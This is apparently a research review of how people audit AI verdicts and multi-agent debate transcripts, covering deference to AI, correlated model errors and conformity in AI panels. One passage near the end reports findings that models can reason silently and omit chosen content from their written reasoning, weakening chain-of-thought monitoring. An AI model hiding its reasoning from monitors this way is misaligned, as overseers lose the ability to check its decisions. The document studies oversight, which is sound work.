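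Following a system's verdicts too readily can still produce better results than not following them. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, before most current models existed. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it beat both when the people were better. Auditors of current systems more often face an AI that is better than they are, so simply accepting its verdicts is a hard baseline to beat.

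### A full debate with a verdict attached

*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an auditor who reads a deliberation transcript. Its system, ED2D, decides whether a news claim is real or fake. Two teams of four agents argue assigned sides through opening statements, rebuttals, a free debate and closing statements. During the free debate, the system gives the teams evidence from sources such as Wikipedia. A panel of judge agents then scores both sides on factuality, sources, reasoning, clarity and ethics. The two sides' scores on each criterion must add up to seven, which rules out a tie. All the agents are copies of GPT-4o with different instructions.

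In one debate, the affirmative team argued that flushing a toilet with the lid open releases pathogens into the air, citing research on the droplets that flushing produces. The other team replied that nobody had shown that this causes disease. The judges sided with the affirmative team, and a reader could see both the whole argument and the decision.

The experiment used claims that editors at Snopes, an American fact-checking website, had investigated in the first half of 2025. The 200 participants each judged ten true and ten false claims. Half saw only claims ED2D had classified correctly, and the other half saw only claims it had got wrong. Within each half, 25 people saw just the claims, 25 also saw ED2D's verdict, the full debate and the retrieved evidence, 25 saw the claims with the Snopes articles, and 25 saw the claims with both the ED2D material and the Snopes articles. Participants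 knew that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

| Claims | Claim only | Verdict, debate and evidence | Expert article | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, system right | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True, system right | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| False, system wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True, system wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

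The system's output raised people's accuracy by about 14 to 17 points when the system was right and lowered it by about 17 points when it was wrong. On false claims that the system had endorsed, people did worse than chance and were also more willing to share the claim. Half of each debate argued for the right answer, so even when the verdict was wrong, people had the case against it in front of them, but they often did not act on it.

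A correct expert article only partly repaired the damage. On false claims that the system had endorsed, people who read both the article and the debate were right 68.0% of the time. That was better than with the claim alone, but 13 points worse than with the article alone.

The experiment had equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts, which the system itself does not produce. Han and colleagues report that on the full set of 448 claims, ED2D was right about 203 false claims and 146 true ones, and wrong about 49 false claims and 50 true ones. That is 349 out of 448, or 77.9%. Weighting readers' accuracy by these numbers gives:

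(203 × 0.804 + 49 × 0.420 + 146 × 0.812 + 50 × 0.520) / 448 = 73.3%

The same calculation gives 65.0% for people who saw only the claim. Reading the debate with its verdict would therefore improve people's accuracy by about eight percentage points, but accepting every verdict unread would improve it by thirteen. The 95% interval for readers' accuracy would be about 70% to 76% if the judgements were independent, but the true interval is wider because each person judged 20 claims.

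In the next table, an answer counts as a flag if it differed from ED2D's verdict, even if the participant never saw the verdict. The rates use the same weights.

| What people saw | Wrong verdicts flagged | Right verdicts flagged | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 64.2% | 34.8% | 0.76 | 0.01 | 65.0% |
| Verdict, debate and evidence | 47.1% | 19.3% | 0.79 | 0.47 | 73.3% |
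| Expert article | 82.0% | 13.1% | 2.04 | 0.10 | 85.8% |
| Both | 71.8% | 10.2% | 1.85 | 0.35 | 85.9% |
| Accept everything | 0% | 0% | – | – | 77.9% |

People who saw the debate and verdict were no better at telling wrong verdicts from right ones than people who saw only the claim, but they were much less willing to disagree. The change in d′, which measures the ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, was 0.04, with an interval at least as wide as −0.2 to 0.3, so a modest improvement or a modest loss is possible. Nearly all of the eight-point gain in accuracy came from agreeing more often with a system that was usually right.

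Over the 448 claims, readers would miss about 17 more errors and raise about 54 fewer false alarms than people who saw only the claim. That trade-off is worthwhile if a missed error is less than about 3.2 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The expert article raised d′ to about 2, so people can judge these claims much better when they have good material. Adding ED2D's output to the article did not change weighted accuracy, because gains on claims the system got right cancelled losses on claims it got wrong. In this experiment, an auditor who already had a reliable source gained nothing overall from the debate and caught fewer errors.

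It is possible to work out when an auditor does better than someone who accepts everything. If the system's accuracy is a, the detection rate is D and the false-alarm rate is F, auditing gains (1 − a)D from errors caught and loses aF from right answers rejected. It improves on the acceptance baseline only if:

a < D / (D + F)

For readers of the debate, this threshold is 0.471/(0.471 + 0.193), or about 71%. ED2D was already more accurate than that. For readers of the expert article, the threshold is about 86%. These thresholds are rough, because people would probably change their behaviour if they learned how accurate a system was, but they show how quickly an improving system becomes more accurate than the people auditing it.

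Deliberation made the verdicts more accurate. GPT-4o alone classified 60.0% of the Snopes claims correctly without evidence and 69.4% with it, while ED2D classified 77.9% correctly. Users would benefit by accepting ED2D's verdicts, whether or not they read the debate.

Han and colleagues also gave some participants ten new claims to judge without any help. People who had earlier read ED2D's debates were right 75.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who had seen only claims. This suggests that reading debates might teach people something about judging claims. But these participants had seen only cases where the system was right, and the researchers did not test those who had read debates with wrong verdicts. The reported scores for readers of Snopes articles are also inconsistent, with an overall score of 78.6% but an average of 81.6% across true and false claims.

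The most important gap is that no group saw ED2D's verdict without the debate. A bare "fake" label might have changed people's answers just as much, in which case the debate added nothing. The debate might also have weakened or strengthened the influence of a wrong label. In the experiment on news headlines by Danry and colleagues, a deceptive label changed beliefs more than adding an explanation did, so the label may well account for much of ED2D's effect.

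### Checking an answer that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which people knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In both, the AI was right about 75% of the questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants knew much about any of these subjects.

In the first experiment, 192 people recorded an initial guess on four questions and then used a chatbot, GPT-3.5, to investigate. The chatbot's answer was right for three of the four. Before using the chatbot, half of the participants read a two-sided explanation, with one AI-written argument for each answer. The others went straight to the chatbot.

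People started at 55% accuracy and finished at 71%, significantly below the 75% they could have reached by accepting the chatbot's answers. Those who had read the two arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who had not. The 73% is not significantly different from 75%, but the planned test found no significant benefit from the arguments overall.

Reading both arguments seemed to help when the chatbot's answer was wrong, which is when an auditor most needs help. People who had read them were right more often in those cases (p < 0.001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when the chatbot was right. Only a quarter of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, a gap of four points overall means a gap of about 16 points on the wrong ones. This would mean the arguments made people better at telling wrong answers from right ones,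 not just more suspicious. But the researchers had not planned to compare the groups on wrong answers, and each participant saw only one, so the result needs repeating.

Across both groups, people reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the chatbot had changed to the right answer by itself. A few successes came from a misplaced click, prior knowledge or an outside source, and six people had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people had caught the chatbot contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Deliberate questioning therefore exposed about one error in five. It may expose fewer with current models, which contradict themselves less obviously than GPT-3.5 did.

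For the second experiment, the researchers wanted people who would work harder and could check outside sources. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, for $17.50 per question. Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. For a Lojban translation, one of the six was what the word "krixa" means, which someone can look up in a dictionary.

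The research guide did not help. People scored 73% with it and 74% without it, and the acceptance baseline was 75%. Those with the guide were no more resistant to wrong answers, and they moved less towards right ones. This may be partly because the guides were poor. In the guides for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged only 39% of the suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

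Online research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when that answer was wrong. This happened even among the 39 participants in a later round, who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer. One participant who had become more confident in a wrong answer explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

That participant's inference is sound in form. Finding nothing against an answer does make the answer more likely to be true, but the increase depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer one time in five and never cast doubt on a right one. Finding nothing should then raise the auditor's confidence only from 75% to 79%:

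0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.79

Someone who becomes nearly certain after such a search greatly overestimates how thorough it was. Similarly, if an opposing model rarely finds the errors in a certain kind of answer, the absence of a good objection in the transcript is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) quotes another participant, who struggled with a legal question and leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". This seems more like a sensible decision by someone who could not audit the answer than like bias. The two are hard to tell apart in the results because both lead people to accept wrong answers.

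Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI output. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than anyone in that group, and two others scored 50.0% and 58.3%. Seeing the answers may have moved both strong and weak researchers' scores towards the system's own. With only ten people, the true average could plausibly be between about 64% and 82%, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4's answers helped or harmed the typical researcher.

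In a well-known and more encouraging study from 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people were right less often when they had questioned the model for longer. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the finding doesn't show that questioning the model made people less accurate. But if their explanation is right, the advantage over the model alone came from people's own knowledge, and it will shrink as models learn nearly everything their auditors know.

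Hiding the verdict may not prevent these effects. Recchia and colleagues point out that an evaluator can often guess what a model would say. For example, someone judging whether a model truthfully claims to share its developers' aims already knows the claim and may have reasons to hope it is true. They call this an implicit consultancy effect, because the evaluator has in effect heard from a single adviser before the debate begins.

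### Discussions between different models

The teams in ED2D differ only in their instructions, and Recchia and colleagues' two-sided explanations came from one model's arguments for both answers. No published experiment appears to have compared showing auditors the system's verdict alongside a discussion between different models with showing them the verdict alone. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that even the simpler situation, where several AIs advise one person, has received little attention.

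Carro and colleagues ran the closest experiment, in which each person exchanged arguments with two AI models. But the person and the models were judging a debate together, and nobody had to audit a verdict.

The best recent comparison of verdicts with and without added material involves a single AI system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that assessed both the photographs and the specifications. One group saw only the AI's overall advice. Other groups also saw what it had concluded from each source, a written explanation, or both. The advice was right 75% of the time.

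People who saw the separate assessments followed the overall advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations had the same effect and also raised accuracy, as following advice more often will when the advice is usually right. Neither made people better at recognising wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues did not test an exchange of arguments, and a debate might expose errors that two separate assessments would not. But unlike Han and colleagues, they included a comparison with the overall advice alone, and their results indicate that extra detail can make people follow a verdict more often without helping them detect its errors.

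The missing experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose people who see only a verdict flag 47% of wrong ones, and a transcript raises that to 57%. Researchers would need about 390 judgements of wrong verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Forty people per group could provide these by judging ten wrong verdicts each, but researchers should recruit more because one person's judgements tend to be similar. They would also need about as many judgements of right verdicts to measure false alarms.

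## How much does agreement among models prove?

How much agreement among models proves depends on how often they make the same mistakes and whether they answered before or after reading each other's answers. Tools that consult several models often treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right, and an auditor may do the same after reading a transcript in which three models all answer 1 April.

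### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states his jury theorem for an odd number of voters choosing between two answers. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that their errors are independent. Independence means that knowing one voter is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three voters, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine.

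A unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a bare majority. Three independent models that are each right 80% of the time will all be right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions and all be wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. With only two possible answers, models that are all wrong also agree with each other, so the share of unanimous answers that are wrong is:

0.008 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 1.5%

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the general formula for independent models. If K models are each right with probability p, a unanimous answer is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^K), where q = 1 − p. If the vote is split, the odds that the majority is right are (p/q)^m, where m is its lead in votes, however many models voted. For models that are right 80% of the time, a 3–0 vote gives odds of 64 to 1, but a 2–1 vote gives only 4 to 1, the same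 as asking one model.

Now suppose that on half the questions, all three models share one model's answer, which is right 80% of the time. On the other half, they answer independently, as before.

Unanimous and wrong: ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.008 = 0.104

Unanimous and right: ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.512 = 0.656

Share of unanimous answers that are wrong: 0.104 / (0.104 + 0.656) ≈ 13.7%

Each model is still right 80% of the time, but a unanimous answer is now about nine times as likely to be wrong. The models also agree on 76% of questions instead of 52%, so the panel looks more certain even though its agreement is weaker evidence. A single model is wrong 20% of the time, so agreement among three still offers some reassurance, but much less than the theorem implies.

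Models can make the same error without copying each other. Suppose a fifth of the questions contain a trap, and each of three models is right on 20% of those and 95% of the rest, which still averages 80%. Even if the models answer each question separately, about 13% of their unanimous answers will be wrong, nearly all of them on trap questions. Clause 9 in the lease example is such a trap, and three models from three companies might all overlook it for the same reason a human reader would.

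### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set of about 14,000 questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

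Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, but if that pattern has continued, the strongest current models may share more of their mistakes than weaker ones did. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so we should expect models to agree on them more often than they would by guessing at random. But that agreement misleads an auditor whatever its cause.

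Kim and colleagues' measure covers only questions that both models got wrong. The theorem also depends on how often models go wrong on the same questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven companies. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always go wrong together. For comparison, the correlation is 0.5 in the example where models share an answer on half of the questions.

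A standard formula converts the average correlation φ into the number of independent votes that k models are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine models provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. Kohli calculated that independent models would have been right on 99.99%. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Some of the apparent errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

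Shared errors also appear on questions closer to the lease example. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%. It follows that in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, some model had given the right answer:

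(98.4 − 84.3) / (100 − 84.3) ≈ 90%

In most of those cases, a record of all 15 answers would include the right one. It would also include many wrong dissenting answers, so the auditor would still need a way to tell whether a dissenting answer was right.

Using models from different companies is an obvious remedy, but how much it helps is in dispute. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

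p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. They then jointly accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one model with an equally accurate one from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which reduces the figure to 8.2%. If both models instead improved to accept 15% of false claims and the correlation stayed at 0.36, the figure would fall to 6.8%.

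The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who read the internal activity of 15 open-weight models instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An auditor choosing a second model should therefore care about its accuracy at least as much as about who made it.

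Choosing the models more carefully gives better results. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, although the reduction was usually below two per 100 questions. The largest reduction, about four per 100, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The diverse groups also gave slightly fewer right answers on that test and left about five more questions per 100 without an answer. That could still be a good result for an auditor, who gets a warning when the models fail to agree but not when they agree on a wrong answer.

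### What happens to agreement after a discussion

Once models have read each other's answers, their votes are no longer independent evidence. A model may change its answer because another model pointed out a mistake, or because it is outnumbered. Models that switch because they are outnumbered can produce complete agreement without adding any information.

If the dissenter among the three independent models in the earlier example gives way whenever the vote is 2–1, every discussion ends in agreement on the majority's initial answer. That answer is wrong 10.4% of the time, so a unanimous answer after discussion is about seven times as likely to be wrong as a unanimous answer before it.

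The next table also shows the results for an auditor who reads no arguments and flags an answer only when the final vote is split. In every row, each model is right 80% of the time before discussion, and the verdict is the majority answer.

| Situation | Unanimous votes | Unanimous answers that are wrong | Wrong verdicts flagged | Right verdicts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models, no discussion | 52% | 1.5% | 92% | 43% |
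| One shared answer on half of the questions, no discussion | 76% | 13.7% | 32% | 23% |
| Independent models, dissenter gives way a quarter of the time | 64% | 5.0% | 69% | 32% |
| Independent models, dissenter always gives way | 100% | 10.4% | 0% | 0% |

Flagging split votes detects errors well when the models are independent (d′ of about 1.6). When the models share an answer on half of the questions, d′ falls to about 0.3. If dissenters always give way, votes never split, so the method finds no errors.

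Real models give way to majorities, though not always. Carro and colleagues, whose experiments with human readers appear above, also had panels of AI judges read a debate, vote and then discuss it over three rounds. They instructed each judge to start with a true or false belief about the general topic, and put judges with the true belief in the majority half of the time.

In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, those rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without the consensus rule, minority judges who started with the true belief gave it up more often (25.8% of the time) than those who started with the false belief (17.7%).

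In groups of seven, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3% but lowered that of panels of copies from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges in the minority on the mixed panels were also more likely to give up a wrong answer (27.8%) than a right one (11.1%). But Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in mixed panels different personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from using different models. The judges were also told what to believe, so some changes of answer may show how firmly a model follows its instructions rather than how it would respond to an argument.

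Discussion can help most when the models have different information, but they often fail to share it. Social psychologists test this in people with a hidden profile task, in which each group member has some facts that the others lack, and the group can find the best option only by combining them. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) adapted the task for language models, and Anthropic ran its own version in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

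Anthropic put four agents in each group and asked them to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. A majority voted for the right option in about 85% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17–36% with the other models, which is worse than chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. According to Anthropic, agents either never mention the facts that only they know, or don't press them once a consensus has formed. An auditor reading the transcript can catch only the second kind of failure, because facts that were never mentioned don't appear in it.

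Facts that models do mention can disappear as the discussion continues. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a starting position and some of the facts about an ethical dispute or a news story. They then tracked which important facts the agents still mentioned after each of three rounds. When copies of GPT-4.1 discussed news stories, 68% of the important facts had disappeared by the end, compared with 19% when the agents wrote three rounds without reading each other. Meanwhile, the agents' positions became more alike.

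A group with one model each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba kept 60% of the important facts, while a group of three OpenAI models kept 36%. Wan and colleagues conclude that mixing models slows the loss. However, a group of only the Google model kept 65% and a group of only the Alibaba model kept 72%, so the mixed group may have done better because it included those models. In all these discussions, the agents' opening statements contained nearly every important fact, so the complete transcript preserves facts that the agreed conclusion leaves out.

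Wan and colleagues also took ethical questions that a single model had answered correctly when given all the facts, and found that groups got 19% of them wrong. This probably overstates the harm, because choosing only questions that a model answered correctly guarantees some decline. A few of those answers were lucky and would have been wrong on a second attempt.

Discussion can also correct a group. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or all three copies of a model. They compared the copies' decision after a debate with a simple vote among three copies that had answered separately. When two or three copies had read the passage, debate was often more accurate than the vote, by up to 24 percentage points. When only one had read it, debate was never significantly better, and on moral questions it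 was 7 to 12 points less accurate, because the misled copy sometimes persuaded the two that would have outvoted it. An auditor who knows only that the models agreed after a debate cannot tell how many of them had started with false information.

### More rounds and the same evidence

Debate among copies of one model that have read the same documents produces few new arguments. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 play a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and decide over two rounds whether a text supported a claim. The median difference in meaning between first-round and second-round arguments was 0.07, where 0 means no difference, so most second-round arguments added almost nothing new.

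The copies' errors were still correlated when they were given different roles. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across six sets of questions. The sceptic's errors were more independent on some sets, but the other two could outvote it. Rewriting the instructions helped little, and 49 of 120 test items remained wrong under all eight versions that Ji tried. A transcript would show three characters with different attitudes reaching the same conclusion, which looks like stronger support than it is.

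Ji's comparison with a single model is less informative. The panel was 8.5 points more accurate on one set of questions and 4.4 points less accurate on another, but the single model was the smaller GPT-5 mini. When Ji compared the panel with a reasoning model instead, the panel was 1.3 points less accurate on the first set. The experiment therefore can't show whether debate itself raised or lowered accuracy.

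Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, report a much worse result for discussion. Five small models each drafted an answer to a question, and GPT-4o either picked the best draft directly or chose a winner after other agents had debated the drafts. Picking directly won 82.5% of the time, and debate won 13.8%. But GPT-4o also decided which method had won, so it was partly judging its own choices, and a second AI judge agreed with it only 68% of the time. The models were also old and weak. The study is a useful reminder to compare discussion with simply choosing the best first answer, but the size of the gap is not a credible measure of how much discussion harms accuracy.

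### Does the transcript record what changed a model's mind?

A transcript shows what each model wrote before and after it changed its answer. The argument just before the change may not have caused it, though readers will naturally assume it did. A model's written explanation may not describe what determined its answer, whether it works alone or in a group, and a group discussion adds influences that can go unmentioned.

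The order of speakers can affect the panel's verdict. Ji ran every discussion in all six orders and found that the first speaker tended to pull the panel towards the verdict its role favoured. On a set of scientific claims, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order, although the range was no more than 4 points on the other sets. Someone reading one of those transcripts would see three arguments, with no sign that a different order might have led to a different verdict.

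The size of the majority may also influence judges. When a minority judge in the panels of Carro and colleagues changed its answer, it had just read both the other judges' arguments and their votes. Comparing many panels shows that minority judges changed their answers more often, but a reader can't tell from a single transcript whether the arguments or the votes were responsible.

A model may also return to the answer it would have given anyway. Wan and colleagues found that the majority position after discussion matched the same model's direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases, even though the agents had started from assigned positions. With only two possible positions, a fair number of these matches would occur by chance. The matches beyond chance suggest that the model's existing tendency influenced the outcome alongside the arguments.

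Recent models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers found a likely cause of the increase in unwritten reasoning. Models that are better at predicting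 text after their initial training can solve more problems without written reasoning.

These tests show that a model could read an objection, work through it silently and write only a conclusion with a plausible justification. An auditor could not tell from the discussion whether the justification came before or after the decision. However, the tests involved single models, so they do not show that models in a discussion conceal why they change their answers.

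Researchers could test a stated reason by running the exchange again without it. If clause 9 is the stated reason for a model's change of vote, they could remove every mention of clause 9 and leave the other models' votes in place. If the model still changes its vote, the change did not depend on clause 9. They would need to repeat the exchange many times, because models can give different answers to identical input.

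### What an auditor can infer

Agreement before discussion is evidence, but multiplying the models' error rates as if they were independent overstates its strength. If three models are each right 80% of the time, their errors have the 0.39 correlation that Kohli measured, and they share answers in the way described above, about 12% of their unanimous answers would be wrong. The panel's record on similar questions with known answers would give a better estimate. The auditor also needs to know what the models read. If all three worked from a summary of the lease that omitted clause 9, their agreement is no evidence of whether clause 9 changes the date.

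When models agree only after a discussion, their first answers are a better measure of the conclusion's independent support than their final ones. A vote that started at 2–1 and ended at 3–0 should count as 2–1 unless the discussion produced a reason that the auditor can check. If the models are independent and equally accurate, a 2–1 vote supports the conclusion no more than one model's answer would. If a system shows only the final agreement, the auditor can't see that the models first disagreed.

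A change of mind deserves more weight when the model moves away from the majority, because pressure to conform cannot easily explain it. Even then, the stated reason matters more than the change. In the council that discussed the lease, one model moved from 1 April to 2 April after reading clause 9, then moved back because ordinary practice counts the day of delivery. It gave a reason each time, and an auditor with the lease can confirm that clause 9 starts the count the day after receipt and that ordinary practice would matter only if the lease did not settle the question. The right answer is therefore 2 April, although the model that cited clause 9 was outvoted.

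## How do people respond when AI advisers agree or disagree?

Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, but an auditor reading a transcript sees only that the models agree. People tend to go along with a unanimous group even when they have good reason not to. In experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s, people answered an easy visual question after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer, and they gave that answer too in 37% of trials. Sasahara and colleagues note that breaking the unanimity can greatly reduce this pressure. If people respond to AI advisers in the same way, a dissenting model might help an auditor resist a wrong majority.

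### Panels of one, three and five advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba tested this on 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether Americans described in census profiles earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether speed daters would want to meet their partners again.

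Participants made a prediction, read the advice and then made a final prediction. In the main study, 260 people had one, three or five advisers. The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the case, such as whether the person is married. Each tree was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction, based on the three factors that had influenced it most. The advisers had no access to each other's predictions, so participants read separate opinions rather than a discussion, and they were given no joint verdict.

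Having three advisers rather than one improved accuracy on two of the three tasks. On the income task, people averaged 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one (p = 0.012). On the dating task, the median score was 68% with three and 64% with one (p = 0.002). The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

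These gains are modest compared with simply accepting the advice. Someone who copied any single adviser would have scored 70%, more than the typical participant scored on the dating task even with three advisers. Three advisers also did not make people better at resisting bad advice. On the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it 49% of the time when a single adviser was wrong, and 38% of the time when the majority of three was wrong. The figures were 73% and 68% for reoffending, and 56% and 58% for dating, and none of these differences was significant. The gains in accuracy may therefore have come from better advice, since a majority of three is usually right more often than one adviser.

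### How a dissenting adviser changes decisions

How the advisers voted mattered much more than how many there were. On the income task, people who were right at first kept their answer against a wrong majority 21% of the time when all three advisers agreed, and 60% of the time when one dissented. The corresponding rates were 42% and 75% on the reoffending task, and 32% and 65% on the dating task.

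But people also kept their first answer more often when it was wrong and the majority was right. The table covers cases in which a person's first answer differed from the majority's. Keeping that answer counts as a flag. The last two columns are calculated with the formulas for d′ and c.

| Task | Vote | Held out against a wrong majority | Held out against a right majority | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
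| Income | 3–0 | 21% | 10% | 0.48 | 1.04 |
| Income | 2–1 | 60% | 54% | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| Reoffending | 3–0 | 42% | 46% | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Reoffending | 2–1 | 75% | 69% | 0.18 | −0.59 |
| Dating | 3–0 | 32% | 41% | −0.24 | 0.35 |
| Dating | 2–1 | 65% | 63% | 0.05 | −0.36 |

Dissent among the advisers made people much more willing to overrule the majority, but barely better at judging when to do so. All the d′ values are low, so people who disagreed with the majority kept their answers at similar rates whether those answers were right or wrong. The values are rough because they come from averages across participants, some of whom had only a few cases of each kind.

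Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose which cases would split the advisers, so the split cases may have differed from the unanimous ones in other ways. On income and dating, people were less confident in their initial answers to the split cases. Lower confidence should have made people more willing to switch, so it is unlikely to explain why they switched less often. A simpler explanation is that there were only two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with a 2–1 majority still agreed with one adviser.

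With five advisers, a single dissenter had a similar effect. On the income task, people held out against a wrong majority 20% of the time when the vote was 5–0, 51% when it was 4–1 and 68% when it was 3–2. They switched to a correct majority 99%, 80% and 31% of the time for the same three votes. On the other two tasks, how often people held out against a wrong majority did not differ significantly between votes, but they switched to a correct majority much less often when the panel split. On the reoffending task, they switched 68% of the time at 5–0, 35% at 4–1 and 22% at 3–2.

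Advice improved people's accuracy on all three tasks when one of the five advisers dissented, but on none when the vote was 3–2. The paper attributes this to confusion and hesitation. A less worrying explanation is that participants had little to gain from following such a narrow majority. If the advisers are independent, a 3–2 majority is no more likely to be right than a single adviser, who is right 70% of the time, and participants were right about 64% of the time before they saw any advice.

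A second study gave 88 new participants three advisers with faces, names and a conversational tone. On average, people were no more accurate with these advisers and followed them no more often, although one participant complained that "the third agent, William, felt a bit pushy". Giving the models in a transcript names and personalities may therefore matter less than showing how they voted.

### Good panels often disagree

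An auditor who takes any disagreement as a sign of trouble will often be alarmed by a reliable panel. In the mathematical model of Sasahara and colleagues, which involves no human participants, adding independent advisers makes the majority more reliable and also makes dissent more common. If K advisers are each right with probability p, and q = 1 − p, the probability that at least one disagrees with the others is:

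1 − pᴷ − qᴷ

For advisers that are right 80% of the time, this gives:

Three advisers: 1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³ = 48.0%

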